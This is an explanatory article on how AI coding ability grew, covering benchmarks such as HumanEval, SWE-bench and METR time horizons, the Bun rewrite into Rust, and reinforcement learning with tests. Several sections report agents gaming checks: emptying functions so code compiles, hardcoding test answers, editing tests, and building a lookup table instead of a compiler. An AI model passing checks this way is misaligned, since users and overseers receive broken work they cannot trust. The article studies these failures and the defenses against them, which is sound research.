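In May 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known pessimistic forecast about coding. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, he offered a $100,000 bet and listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029. Fortune (2022) reported that he compiled the list with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The fourth item was that AI would not "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries would not count.

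The deadline has not arrived, and the outcome may depend on the wording. Suppose that bugs occur at random and a very careful programmer averages one per 1,000 lines. The chance that 10,000 lines contain none is about 1 in 22,000. At one bug per 10,000 lines, the chance is still only 37%, and few people would call that reliable. A machine could be much better than most professional programmers and still fail. Proving that a program of this size has no bugs is also hard, because testing can show only that nobody has found one.

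The ban on gluing libraries together is hard to apply because nearly all modern software relies on libraries, and Marcus did not say how much reuse is too much. A reader of Marcus asked whether the machine had to write all 10,000 lines in one go. The answer might determine whether an agent that writes, tests and repairs a program over several hours would pass.

The forecasting-site question *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* dropped the strict "bug-free" standard because its author considered it silly and untestable. Participants gave the relaxed version an 80% chance in July 2025. The question also covers all of 2029, whereas Marcus's text could mean the start of that year.

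Marcus did not claim that this one task needed general intelligence. Musk would win only if AI managed at least three of the five tasks, and Marcus later specified that a single system had to manage them. Under his rules, a machine that could write perfect software but do none of the other tasks would not count as general.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Date | Order | Did programming need general intelligence? |
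|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 and 1966 | Twentieth century for an ultraintelligent machine: wrong | General ability before machine design: wrong for software so far | Not claimed; his argument starts from a machine that already has it |
| Yudkowsky, 2000–02 | No date for programming | Programming before human-level generality: right so far | Needed some, but less than the human level: plausible |
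| Foresight Institute, 2009 | None | Programming no earlier than general ability: wrong for ordinary software | Yes: wrong for ordinary software, open for AI design |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | "A decade or two": still open | Accountants well before developers: apparently wrong | Not claimed |
| AI Impacts, 2016 (quicksort) | About 2024: a few years late, or unscored under the strict wording | Simple code decades before general ability: right so far | No, by implication: right |
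| Marcus, 2022 | Not in 2029: still open | None given | Not claimed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 (payment site) | 2028: probably early enough, depending on the standard | Coding about two decades before general ability: still open | No, by implication: looks right |

### Does "real" software engineering still need it?

Someone who believed that programming was AI-complete can reply that writing code was never the hard part. Kang and Shaw (2024) distinguish routine design, which deals with familiar problems and reuses a lot of earlier work, from innovative design, which finds new solutions to unfamiliar problems. They expect the innovative parts to resist automation most.

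This reply is partly fair, because texts written long before language models could program already said that the difficulty lay beyond the code. Hall wrote in 2009 about new concepts and representations, and Simon in 1986 about informal problems. But Hall's mentor had also said that understanding English requests required general AI, and Rich and Waters had treated expertise in every field as superhuman. Language models now have the first ability and a good part of the second. Anyone who once counted these among the hard parts of software engineering, but now excludes them from "real" software engineering, has changed the definition.

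Kang and Shaw's version avoids this problem, but it is a weaker claim. They say innovative work will be the most resistant to automation, which could be true even if a machine with no general intelligence eventually did that work. The claim is also hard to test, because once an agent has solved an unfamiliar problem, people can decide the problem was routine after all. A fair test would name the problem beforehand, as Marcus did. For example, a hospital could ask an agent to replace a scheduling system that its staff dislike for reasons they can't quite explain, then ask the staff a year later whether the new one was better.

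Rich and Waters anticipated another way the definition of programming could change. They predicted that users of automatic programming would become programmers themselves, as people with large spreadsheets already had, because they would still have to write their instructions carefully, find the mistakes in them and keep them up to date. On this view, a person who spends a day correcting the instructions they gave an agent is programming. The claim that machines can't program without us would then stay true for as long as anyone has to say what they want, whatever the machines can do.

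A better defence of the AI-completeness claim is that coding skill did not arrive in a narrow program that knew only code. Systems that searched through possible programs stalled at a handful of steps, while the ones that got much further were language models that could also translate, summarise contracts and explain biology. Perhaps useful programming needs broad knowledge of the world because programs are about the world. If so, Hall was right that the skill would not come from a specialised module, but overestimated how much intelligence had to come with it. According to Anthropic, the same models that write expert code are still well below skilled people at choosing research goals.

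If so, a system that programs well would probably also know something about other subjects, including dangerous ones such as biology, though it may be much worse at them. Hall's strongest claim was that an AI able to improve its own code significantly would need far more than the skill to "knock together yet another instant-messaging client". Coding agents can build such a client, but that does not settle whether they can do the research needed to make a better AI.

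## How did language models learn to build software on their own?

In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write simple Python functions, although its developers had not trained it specifically to program. In May 2026, coding agents working under one engineer translated a program of more than half a million lines into another language in eleven days. Results from before 2025 show how fast the skill grew, but they are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

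### Single functions, 2021–22

OpenAI's researchers thought that a model specialising in code could do much better than GPT-3. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained one, Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. To their surprise, starting from a model already trained on ordinary text gave no better results than starting from scratch, though training went faster. They suggested that there might be so much code to learn from that the earlier training no longer mattered. To write short functions, at least, a model may need little general knowledge beyond what it learns from code and its comments.

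The researchers tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The model writes the rest, and a computer runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests. The researchers used tests instead of comparing the model's text with a reference solution because two correct programs can look very different. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

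GPT-3 solved none of the problems, and Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt. The researchers also wanted to know how often at least one of *k* attempts would pass, a measure known as pass@k. Generating exactly *k* programs and looking for a success would leave too much to luck. They generated a larger number *n*, counted the *c* programs that passed, and calculated for each problem:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

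Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, so the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes 10 programs, 2 of them pass, and *k* is 5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 56 of them contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.8⁵, gives 0.67 because it allows the same program to be chosen more than once.

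Codex solved many more problems when it was allowed repeated attempts. On one of the harder problems it had a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, or about 39% over a hundred attempts. A version with extra training on correct functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and 77.5% when it made a hundred attempts and the researchers used the tests to choose among them. When they instead chose the program the model had assigned the highest average probability, the score was 44.5%. Codex could often produce a correct program, but without the tests there was no good way to identify it.

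GitHub Copilot, which ran on a version of Codex, appeared as a preview in June 2021. It suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed, and the programmer did this sorting by accepting or ignoring them.

AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, automated the sorting for programming competitions. It generated up to a million programs for a problem and discarded those that failed the sample tests in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on further inputs and submitted no more than ten. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode would have ranked around the middle of the field in ten recent contests. Its underlying models were not obviously better than Codex. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists a small AlphaCode model as solving 14.2% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and a Codex model of about the same size as solving 16.2%.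 Much of AlphaCode's success therefore probably came from its larger models and the filtering.

### Real bug reports

By 2023 the best model in that survey solved 69.5% of HumanEval at the first attempt, so the test had less and less room to measure improvement. It also left out most of what programmers do, since they spend more time changing large existing programs than writing short functions from scratch.

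SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, tests models on 2,294 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Suppose someone reported that a program prints the wrong date when the month has 31 days, and a developer fixed the fault and added a test for it. The researchers give the model the bug report and the project's code from just before the fix. The model proposes a change without seeing the developer's test. The change counts as a solution if it makes that test pass and doesn't break anything that worked before.

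Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software developers had checked for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Most later scores refer to this easier set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of it in October 2024. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* put the best score at about 64% when *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, and at 75% that August. Progress was fast, but the forecast in *AI 2027* had been 85% by the end of August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81% in November.

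As scores rose, the remaining failures were increasingly due to faults in the benchmark. A hidden test may require a particular function name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair fails. The developers' fixes had also been public for years, so a model might have seen them in training. OpenAI's audit found both faults, and in February 2026 the company abandoned SWE-bench Verified. It had recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July after another audit.

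Scores can be too low because of unfair tests or too high because of leaked answers. Faulty tests can't explain a rise from 2% to about 80%, though leaked answers and the easier set may explain part of it. But a difference of a few points between two strong models means very little. A project may also refuse a solution that passes the tests. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, human maintainers rejected half of the passing changes over code quality and broken conventions.

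### From a model to an agent

In the experiment behind the 1.96%, a search program chose files for the model, which wrote its change in one go without running anything. Much of the later improvement came from letting models explore the code and try things out. In 2024 researchers at Princeton gave GPT-4 commands for searching, viewing and editing files and running programs. It solved about 12% of SWE-bench with these tools, compared with less than 2% without them.

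Because the harness keeps resending the history, an agent also needs a model that can process a lot of text at once. GPT-3 could handle about 2,000 tokens, enough for perhaps 200 lines of code. By 2025 leading models could handle 200,000 or more. But 200,000 tokens is only about 20,000 lines, so an agent working on a large program still has to search for the relevant parts.

Developers also changed how they trained the models. Finished code on GitHub rarely shows the failed attempts behind it, so a model trained only on that code gets few examples of a programmer running a test, misreading the error and trying again. Reinforcement learning gave models practice at testing and revising code by rewarding attempts whose final code passed the tests.

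Self-testing matters most on long jobs. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, the model gets each one right 98% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The job then succeeds only 36% of the time. If the model finds and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes by running its own tests, the success rate rises to 90%.

Several companies then released coding agents as products in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February and to everyone in May. OpenAI released a coding agent that runs on the programmer's own computer in April and one that runs on OpenAI's servers in May, reusing the name Codex for both. GitHub added an agent to Copilot in May, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Copilot's new agent could propose a fix from a bug report, whereas the 2021 version suggested the rest of a line of code.

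### Measuring how long a task agents can do

A score for repairing bugs doesn't show how large a job an agent can finish. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks METR has only an estimate.
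2. The agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. People check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the score without really doing the task.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The point at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

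A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and the odds vary from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

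| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
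| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of METR's figure) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first five rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made recent models look better than they were. The mistake was in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. A February copy of Wikipedia's article on METR gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 and a half hours, which the correction cut to about 12. The growth was still fast enough to surprise specialists. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that her mid-January forecasts for software already felt much too conservative a month later.

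The speed of this growth depends on the period and the tasks measured. In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year and the second by 17, so forecasts that extend different parts of the same chart soon differ widely.

Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that longer tasks are not always harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that the chart overstates progress in 2023 and 2024 relative to later progress.

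### Reliability, and the sixteen-hour ceiling

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is useful because few people would give a job to a worker who fails half the time. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon. For GPT-5, according to tdko, it was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% on the original set of tasks. Fitting the formula to those two figures gives a β of about 0.8 and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The same fit would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at roughly half a minute, but this extrapolates far beyond the two figures. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and the results would depend heavily on any faulty ones.

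Before the correction, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was fourteen times its 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. For GPT-5, the ratio was between five and six. The wider gap could mean that newer models can sometimes do very long tasks but have improved less at doing shorter ones reliably. However, METR considers the trends in the two horizons very similar, and its measurements are weakest for the longest tasks, so the wider gap may be partly an artefact.

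That weakness became serious with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of the tasks, its curve reaches 50% at a length beyond nearly all the data, and one or two results can move that point by days. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. METR therefore warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" is good evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger than its predecessors, but it doesn't show how much stronger.

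Even below that limit, a task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. In METR's first measurement of Opus 4.5, the model solved a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen, according to a participant in the discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. Cheating has also become a problem, and Metavert reports that it prevented METR from producing a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

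METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

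A company's internal records suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of tasks AI can do in real work.

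Part of the gap may come from whose time each estimate measures. METR times people who are new to the code, and it acknowledges that professionals who knew the project would be faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own staff, a task it rates at three hours might count as a day or more on METR's scale. Naam is right that the kind of task also matters. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. A 16-hour horizon is therefore a poor basis for predicting how well an agent will do on an ordinary two-day assignment at work.

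### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version by hand in a year, in a language called Zig. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, and kept having crashes and memory leaks. Zig programmers have to release memory themselves, and can easily release it twice or forget to release it. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes or releases the memory automatically.

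*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) estimates that translating Bun into Rust would have taken about a year for three engineers who knew the code. Such projects also tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can grow to more than two years, because developers keep adding features to the old program and then have to add them to the new one.

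Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he had agents translate all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece of Rust, and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

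The Rust compiler then listed about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Some agents emptied functions that would not compile, which met the instruction to make everything compile but left those functions untranslated. Earlier, agents had erased one another's unsaved work. Both times, Sumner changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

Bun's tests came last. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the new version. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

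Sumner has a conflict of interest because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. The estimate of three engineer-years is his own, and nobody did the job by hand for comparison. But the result is easy to check. He wrote that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026) found convincing signs of the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

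The translation introduced 19 known regressions, meaning faults that the old version did not have. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, though users may find more. One came from a line of code that did necessary work inside a check. Zig performs such checks in every version of the program, but Rust drops this kind from the version that users receive, so the work was skipped there. The Rust line looked almost the same as the Zig line, and it worked in the developers' version.

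Few large software projects suit agents as well as this one did. The old program defined everything the new one should do, so nobody had to write a specification or guess what users wanted. In Brooks's terms, Sumner and his team had already done nearly all the essential work. Bun's tests make more than a million checks, and because the tests are in TypeScript, they worked on the Rust version unchanged. The compiler caught many of the remaining mistakes and showed exactly where they were. Sumner knew the program thoroughly, had translated a similar one by hand before, and spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions.

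The work also split easily into pieces, so three engineer-years of it can't count as a three-year time horizon. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Translating 1,448 files was partly like that, though making the translated files work together was not. A team building a new kind of program would first have to decide what the program should do, without a finished version to copy or a million checks to run.

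## Why did coding improve so fast?

Few programming jobs suit agents as well as the Bun translation did, but coding in general has several features that could explain why models learned it so quickly:

- There is a lot of public code, often with its earlier versions and the discussions behind each change.
- A computer can check whether code works.
- Programmers work almost entirely in text.
- Failed attempts are cheap and easy to undo.
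- The people who build AI models write code themselves, so they notice a model's mistakes.
- Customers pay for it.

Coding has all six features, so we can't tell from coding alone which of them mattered. But other skills have only some of them, and some programming languages have hardly any public code.

### Learning from public code

Public code probably explains most of the progress before 2025. The rise in HumanEval scores up to 2023 came mainly from training larger models to predict more text and code. Training against automatic checks became important later. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says it became a major stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

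*Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) gives three reasons why code suits a model that learns by prediction. Its grammar is strict, so a program with a missing bracket fails where a clumsy sentence would still make sense. Many mistakes are local, such as using an undefined variable. Code is also made of reusable parts. A sorting function works the same way in a web server as in a payroll system, so what a model learns from one project helps with another. Prediction also corrects the model at every token, while a test gives a single pass or fail for the whole program and doesn't show where the mistake is. For this reason, Zhao thinks prediction has taught models more than trial and error has.

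But public projects can supply training tasks as well as text, because their records of fixed bugs often include tests. SWE-bench used such records to build a benchmark. Since much of the automatic checking came with the data, the two explanations are hard to separate.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy put more weight on text and tools. Programmers already had software that displays every change to a file, so an agent's edits were easy to review. Slides are visual, and they had no comparable software. Patel replied that models had disappointed him even at text-only jobs, such as rewriting transcripts. A friend of his had tried many methods, including extra training, to get models to write good flashcards, and was never satisfied. Patel's objection is a good one, because flashcards are as textual as code. They differ from code in that no program can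 test whether a flashcard works.

### One round of training with tests

Training with verifiable rewards means letting a model practise on tasks that a program can mark. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes how this works for software repair. Suppose again that a program prints the wrong date:

1. The model receives the bug report and the project's code.
2. It makes eight separate attempts, each a full session of reading files, editing and running commands. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
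3. A program runs the tests on each finished repair and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts become less likely.

For step 4, many researchers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. As *Structure Over Scale* (2026) sets it out, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score of an attempt is:

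score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. If six attempts had passed, each pass would have scored only about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one.

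*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes the limit on the update in step 5 as a cap on how far each token's probability may usefully move. If the cap is 20% and a token's probability starts at 10%, the update stops raising it at 12% in a passing attempt and stops lowering it at 8% in a failing one. Without a limit, one lucky group could change the model too much.

Every token in an attempt gets the same score. If a passing attempt included ten minutes of pointless searching, the update makes that searching more likely too. The method relies on thousands of other tasks to cancel this out, since useful steps should turn up in passing attempts more often than useless ones.

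If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the tests. A model that solves a task once in a thousand tries will succeed at least once in only about one in 125 groups of eight, compared with nine in ten for a model that solves it a quarter of the time. This kind of practice therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, and for coding, models got that far by learning from public code.

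### Passing the tests without doing the task

Suppose that only one of the two passing attempts repaired the date calculation. The other added a line that returns the expected answer whenever the program receives the date used in the test. Both earn a reward of 1 and score +1.73, so training makes both approaches more likely. A different scoring formula wouldn't help, because both attempts would still pass the test. The agents that emptied Bun's functions to make them compile had found a similar shortcut.

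*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several forms of this reward hacking in software tasks. Agents change the tests or the expected outputs, write code that recognises the sample inputs, or plan their repair around how the marking program works. Developers can block some of this. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which trains agents that use both code and a screen, the marking program starts from a clean copy of the project, adds only the edits the agent was allowed to make, and rebuilds everything before running the tests. An agent therefore can't gain anything by rewriting a test, but it could still write code that works only for inputs it expects the tests to use.

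How often agents cheat depends heavily on the task. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and found that they wrote the test answers into their code on 0 to 2.1% of 145 clearly described problems. On nine ambiguous problems, one agent did this on two, another on three and the third on four (22%, 33% and 44%), though such a small sample gives only rough rates. The difference makes sense, because copying the expected outputs may be the surest way to pass when the description doesn't settle what the program should do.

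Larger programs leave more room for code that passes its tests but doesn't work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as each command of a database, while hidden tests used the features together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points on systems of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on systems of over 25,000 lines. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their answers.

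*SpecBench* counts the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, which is too strict. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that code can pass visible tests and fail hidden ones through ordinary error, and it counts only confirmed cheating. An agent may have tried honestly and still built a database that handles two commands separately but not together. *SpecBench* is better evidence of how little passing a test proves about a large program than of how often agents cheat.

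It also found smaller gaps in stronger models, whereas *ImpossibleBench* (2025) found that stronger models generally cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* uses tasks that can't be passed honestly, so every pass is a cheat. Both results could be right if stronger models need to cheat less often but are better at finding ways to cheat when honest work can't succeed. None of these studies shows how much of the cheating came from training with tests, although that training would reward it.

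### Is a good check enough?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy the task is to verify. The tasks best suited to training have an agreed standard of success and a check that takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank good solutions above adequate ones. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This is weak support, because people rarely build benchmarks from tasks they can't easily mark, which leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

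A better test keeps the method of checking answers the same and varies the amount of training data. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short problems, each with the same six tests in every programming language. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript, but never more than about 11% in five obscure languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and programs in another, Shakespeare, read like a play. GitHub had about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare.

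So an automatic check is not enough by itself. But the experiment can't show that missing data explains the whole gap, because their inventors made these languages awkward on purpose and no company has a commercial reason to train models on them.

In a follow-up, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let models work as agents with their own files and unlimited test runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took part in both experiments, and its results on Brainfuck changed enormously:

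| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Revise its program up to five times after seeing the output | 5 |
| Work as an agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Work as an agent, free to write Python that generates Brainfuck | 79 |

The experiments differed in other ways, so the table shows only roughly how much each change contributed. More tools and more checking added 24 solved problems, and access to a language with abundant public code added another 50. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, solved only four with the same tools.

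Languages with some public code and real commercial value lie between these extremes. One example is ABAP, the language of SAP's business software. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 19% of the benchmark's problems at first and 53% after two rounds of compiler error messages. GPT-5 had learned enough ABAP to use this feedback.

Mathematics resembles coding in the ways that matter for training. It is textual, it has plenty of training data, and a program can instantly check final answers against an answer key. It also improved very quickly, although far fewer customers pay for mathematics than for software, so strong demand doesn't seem necessary for fast progress. Demand isn't sufficient either, since companies spend heavily on accounting and consulting, where Patel saw no comparable gains in 2025. He observed that coding dominated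 the revenue AI companies earned from selling access to their models, but that revenue may be as much a result of coding skill as a cause of it.

A developer's choice of what to work on can matter even when no market exists. In a 2026 talk (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), Karpathy recalled that chess skill jumped between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributed the jump to someone at OpenAI adding a large amount of chess data, an explanation he had read online. He concluded that models become good at what is "verifiable" and what "labs care" about. The second condition makes the theory more accurate but less useful for forecasting, because outsiders often learn what a lab cared about only after the skill appears.

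The effect of AI developers using their own coding tools is harder to isolate. They surely find faults faster by using them, but they also write reports and prepare slides, and models did not learn those jobs as quickly.

Like coding, using a computer through its screen is digital work, and programs can often check the result, for example by looking for the right file in the right folder. But people have published far fewer recordings of clicks than lines of code, and some actions, such as buying a ticket on a live website, can't be undone. In July 2025, METR compared several fields and found that time horizons for this kind of work were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but were growing at a similar rate. Coding's lead at that point was mostly a head start, which fits a difference in data better than a difference in how well practice works.

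Physical work is at a disadvantage in nearly every respect. Karpathy writes in *Verifiability* that practice requires an environment where a model can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. If a robot takes a minute to fold a towel and a person takes another minute to unfold it, the robot gets 720 attempts a day. A company can run that many coding attempts in parallel in minutes. Simulation is faster, but simulated towels don't behave quite like real ones. Robots also lack a public record of skilled movements comparable to GitHub, so their slow progress can't show whether data or practice matters more.

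The order in which AI skills improved makes more sense if models first need enough data to succeed occasionally and can then improve a great deal with practice, provided a developer thinks the skill is worth the expense. Checkability alone does not predict this order, because it would put Brainfuck level with Python and computer use close behind mathematics.

### What this predicts for AI research

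AI companies have the motive and the private data to train models for AI research. The explanation therefore predicts that the order in which AI learns the parts of research will depend mostly on how quickly and reliably someone can grade work on each part.

| Part of AI research | How people judge the result | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Make training code faster without changing its output | A timer and an automatic comparison, in minutes | Early |
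| Lower a small model's error rate with a fixed amount of computing power | One number, in hours | Early |
| Find out why a training run failed | Repair it and run it again, in hours or days | In between |
| Predict whether an improvement will survive in a much larger model | One expensive training run, in weeks or months | Late |
| Choose which of twenty ideas to pursue | Colleagues' opinions, then results months later, and none for the ideas nobody tried | Late |

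AI systems can practice speeding up code much faster than they can practice designing leading models. Checking eight attempts at each of a thousand code-speeding tasks, at five minutes per check, would take a hundred machines less than seven hours. Eight attempts at designing a leading model could require eight training runs of three months each, and would produce scores for only one task.

Google's AlphaEvolve already works on the kind of problem that AI learns to solve early. It proposes many solutions, measures them and builds on the best. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with his five properties within a few years. But fast scoring also encourages cheating. An agent told to lower a model's error rate could train the model on the test questions, which would lower the measured error without making the model better. Some early progress may therefore look better than it is until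 a person inspects it.

The late parts could also arrive sooner than the table suggests. Karpathy thinks developers can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and he suggests using a council of models to judge writing. A similar council could rate research ideas within seconds. But training against its ratings would favour ideas that score well, whether or not they work, and finding out which ones work would still take experiments.

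Judgement might instead develop as a by-product of practice on easier tasks, but an example from Karpathy's 2026 talk gives some reason to doubt this. He said a leading model could reorganise 100,000 lines of code and still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, leaving the car at home. This is one anecdote, and developers tend to fix such mistakes once they become well known. The evidence against the prediction would be stronger if agents learned to choose good research directions as early as they learned to speed up code.

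## How much does AI-written code help in ordinary software work?

The argument about AI research depends on skill at coding tests turning into finished, useful software. Studies of working programmers suggest that this happens only in part. By early 2026, coding agents were helping programmers write far more code, but the number of software releases grew much less, and total use of new apps did not increase.

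Some of the loss arises because code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. Maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed SWE-bench's tests. METR (2026) obtained that figure by showing four maintainers 296 AI-written repairs without telling them who had written each one. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and the figure of one half is adjusted for this. Some of the AI repairs were untidy, some broke other parts of the program, and some did not fix the reported fault.

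The agents, from mid-2024 to late 2025, had one attempt and no chance to respond to criticism. Many of the rejected repairs may have needed only a few more minutes of work. But someone has to do that work, so a benchmark score can't show how much time an agent saves.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

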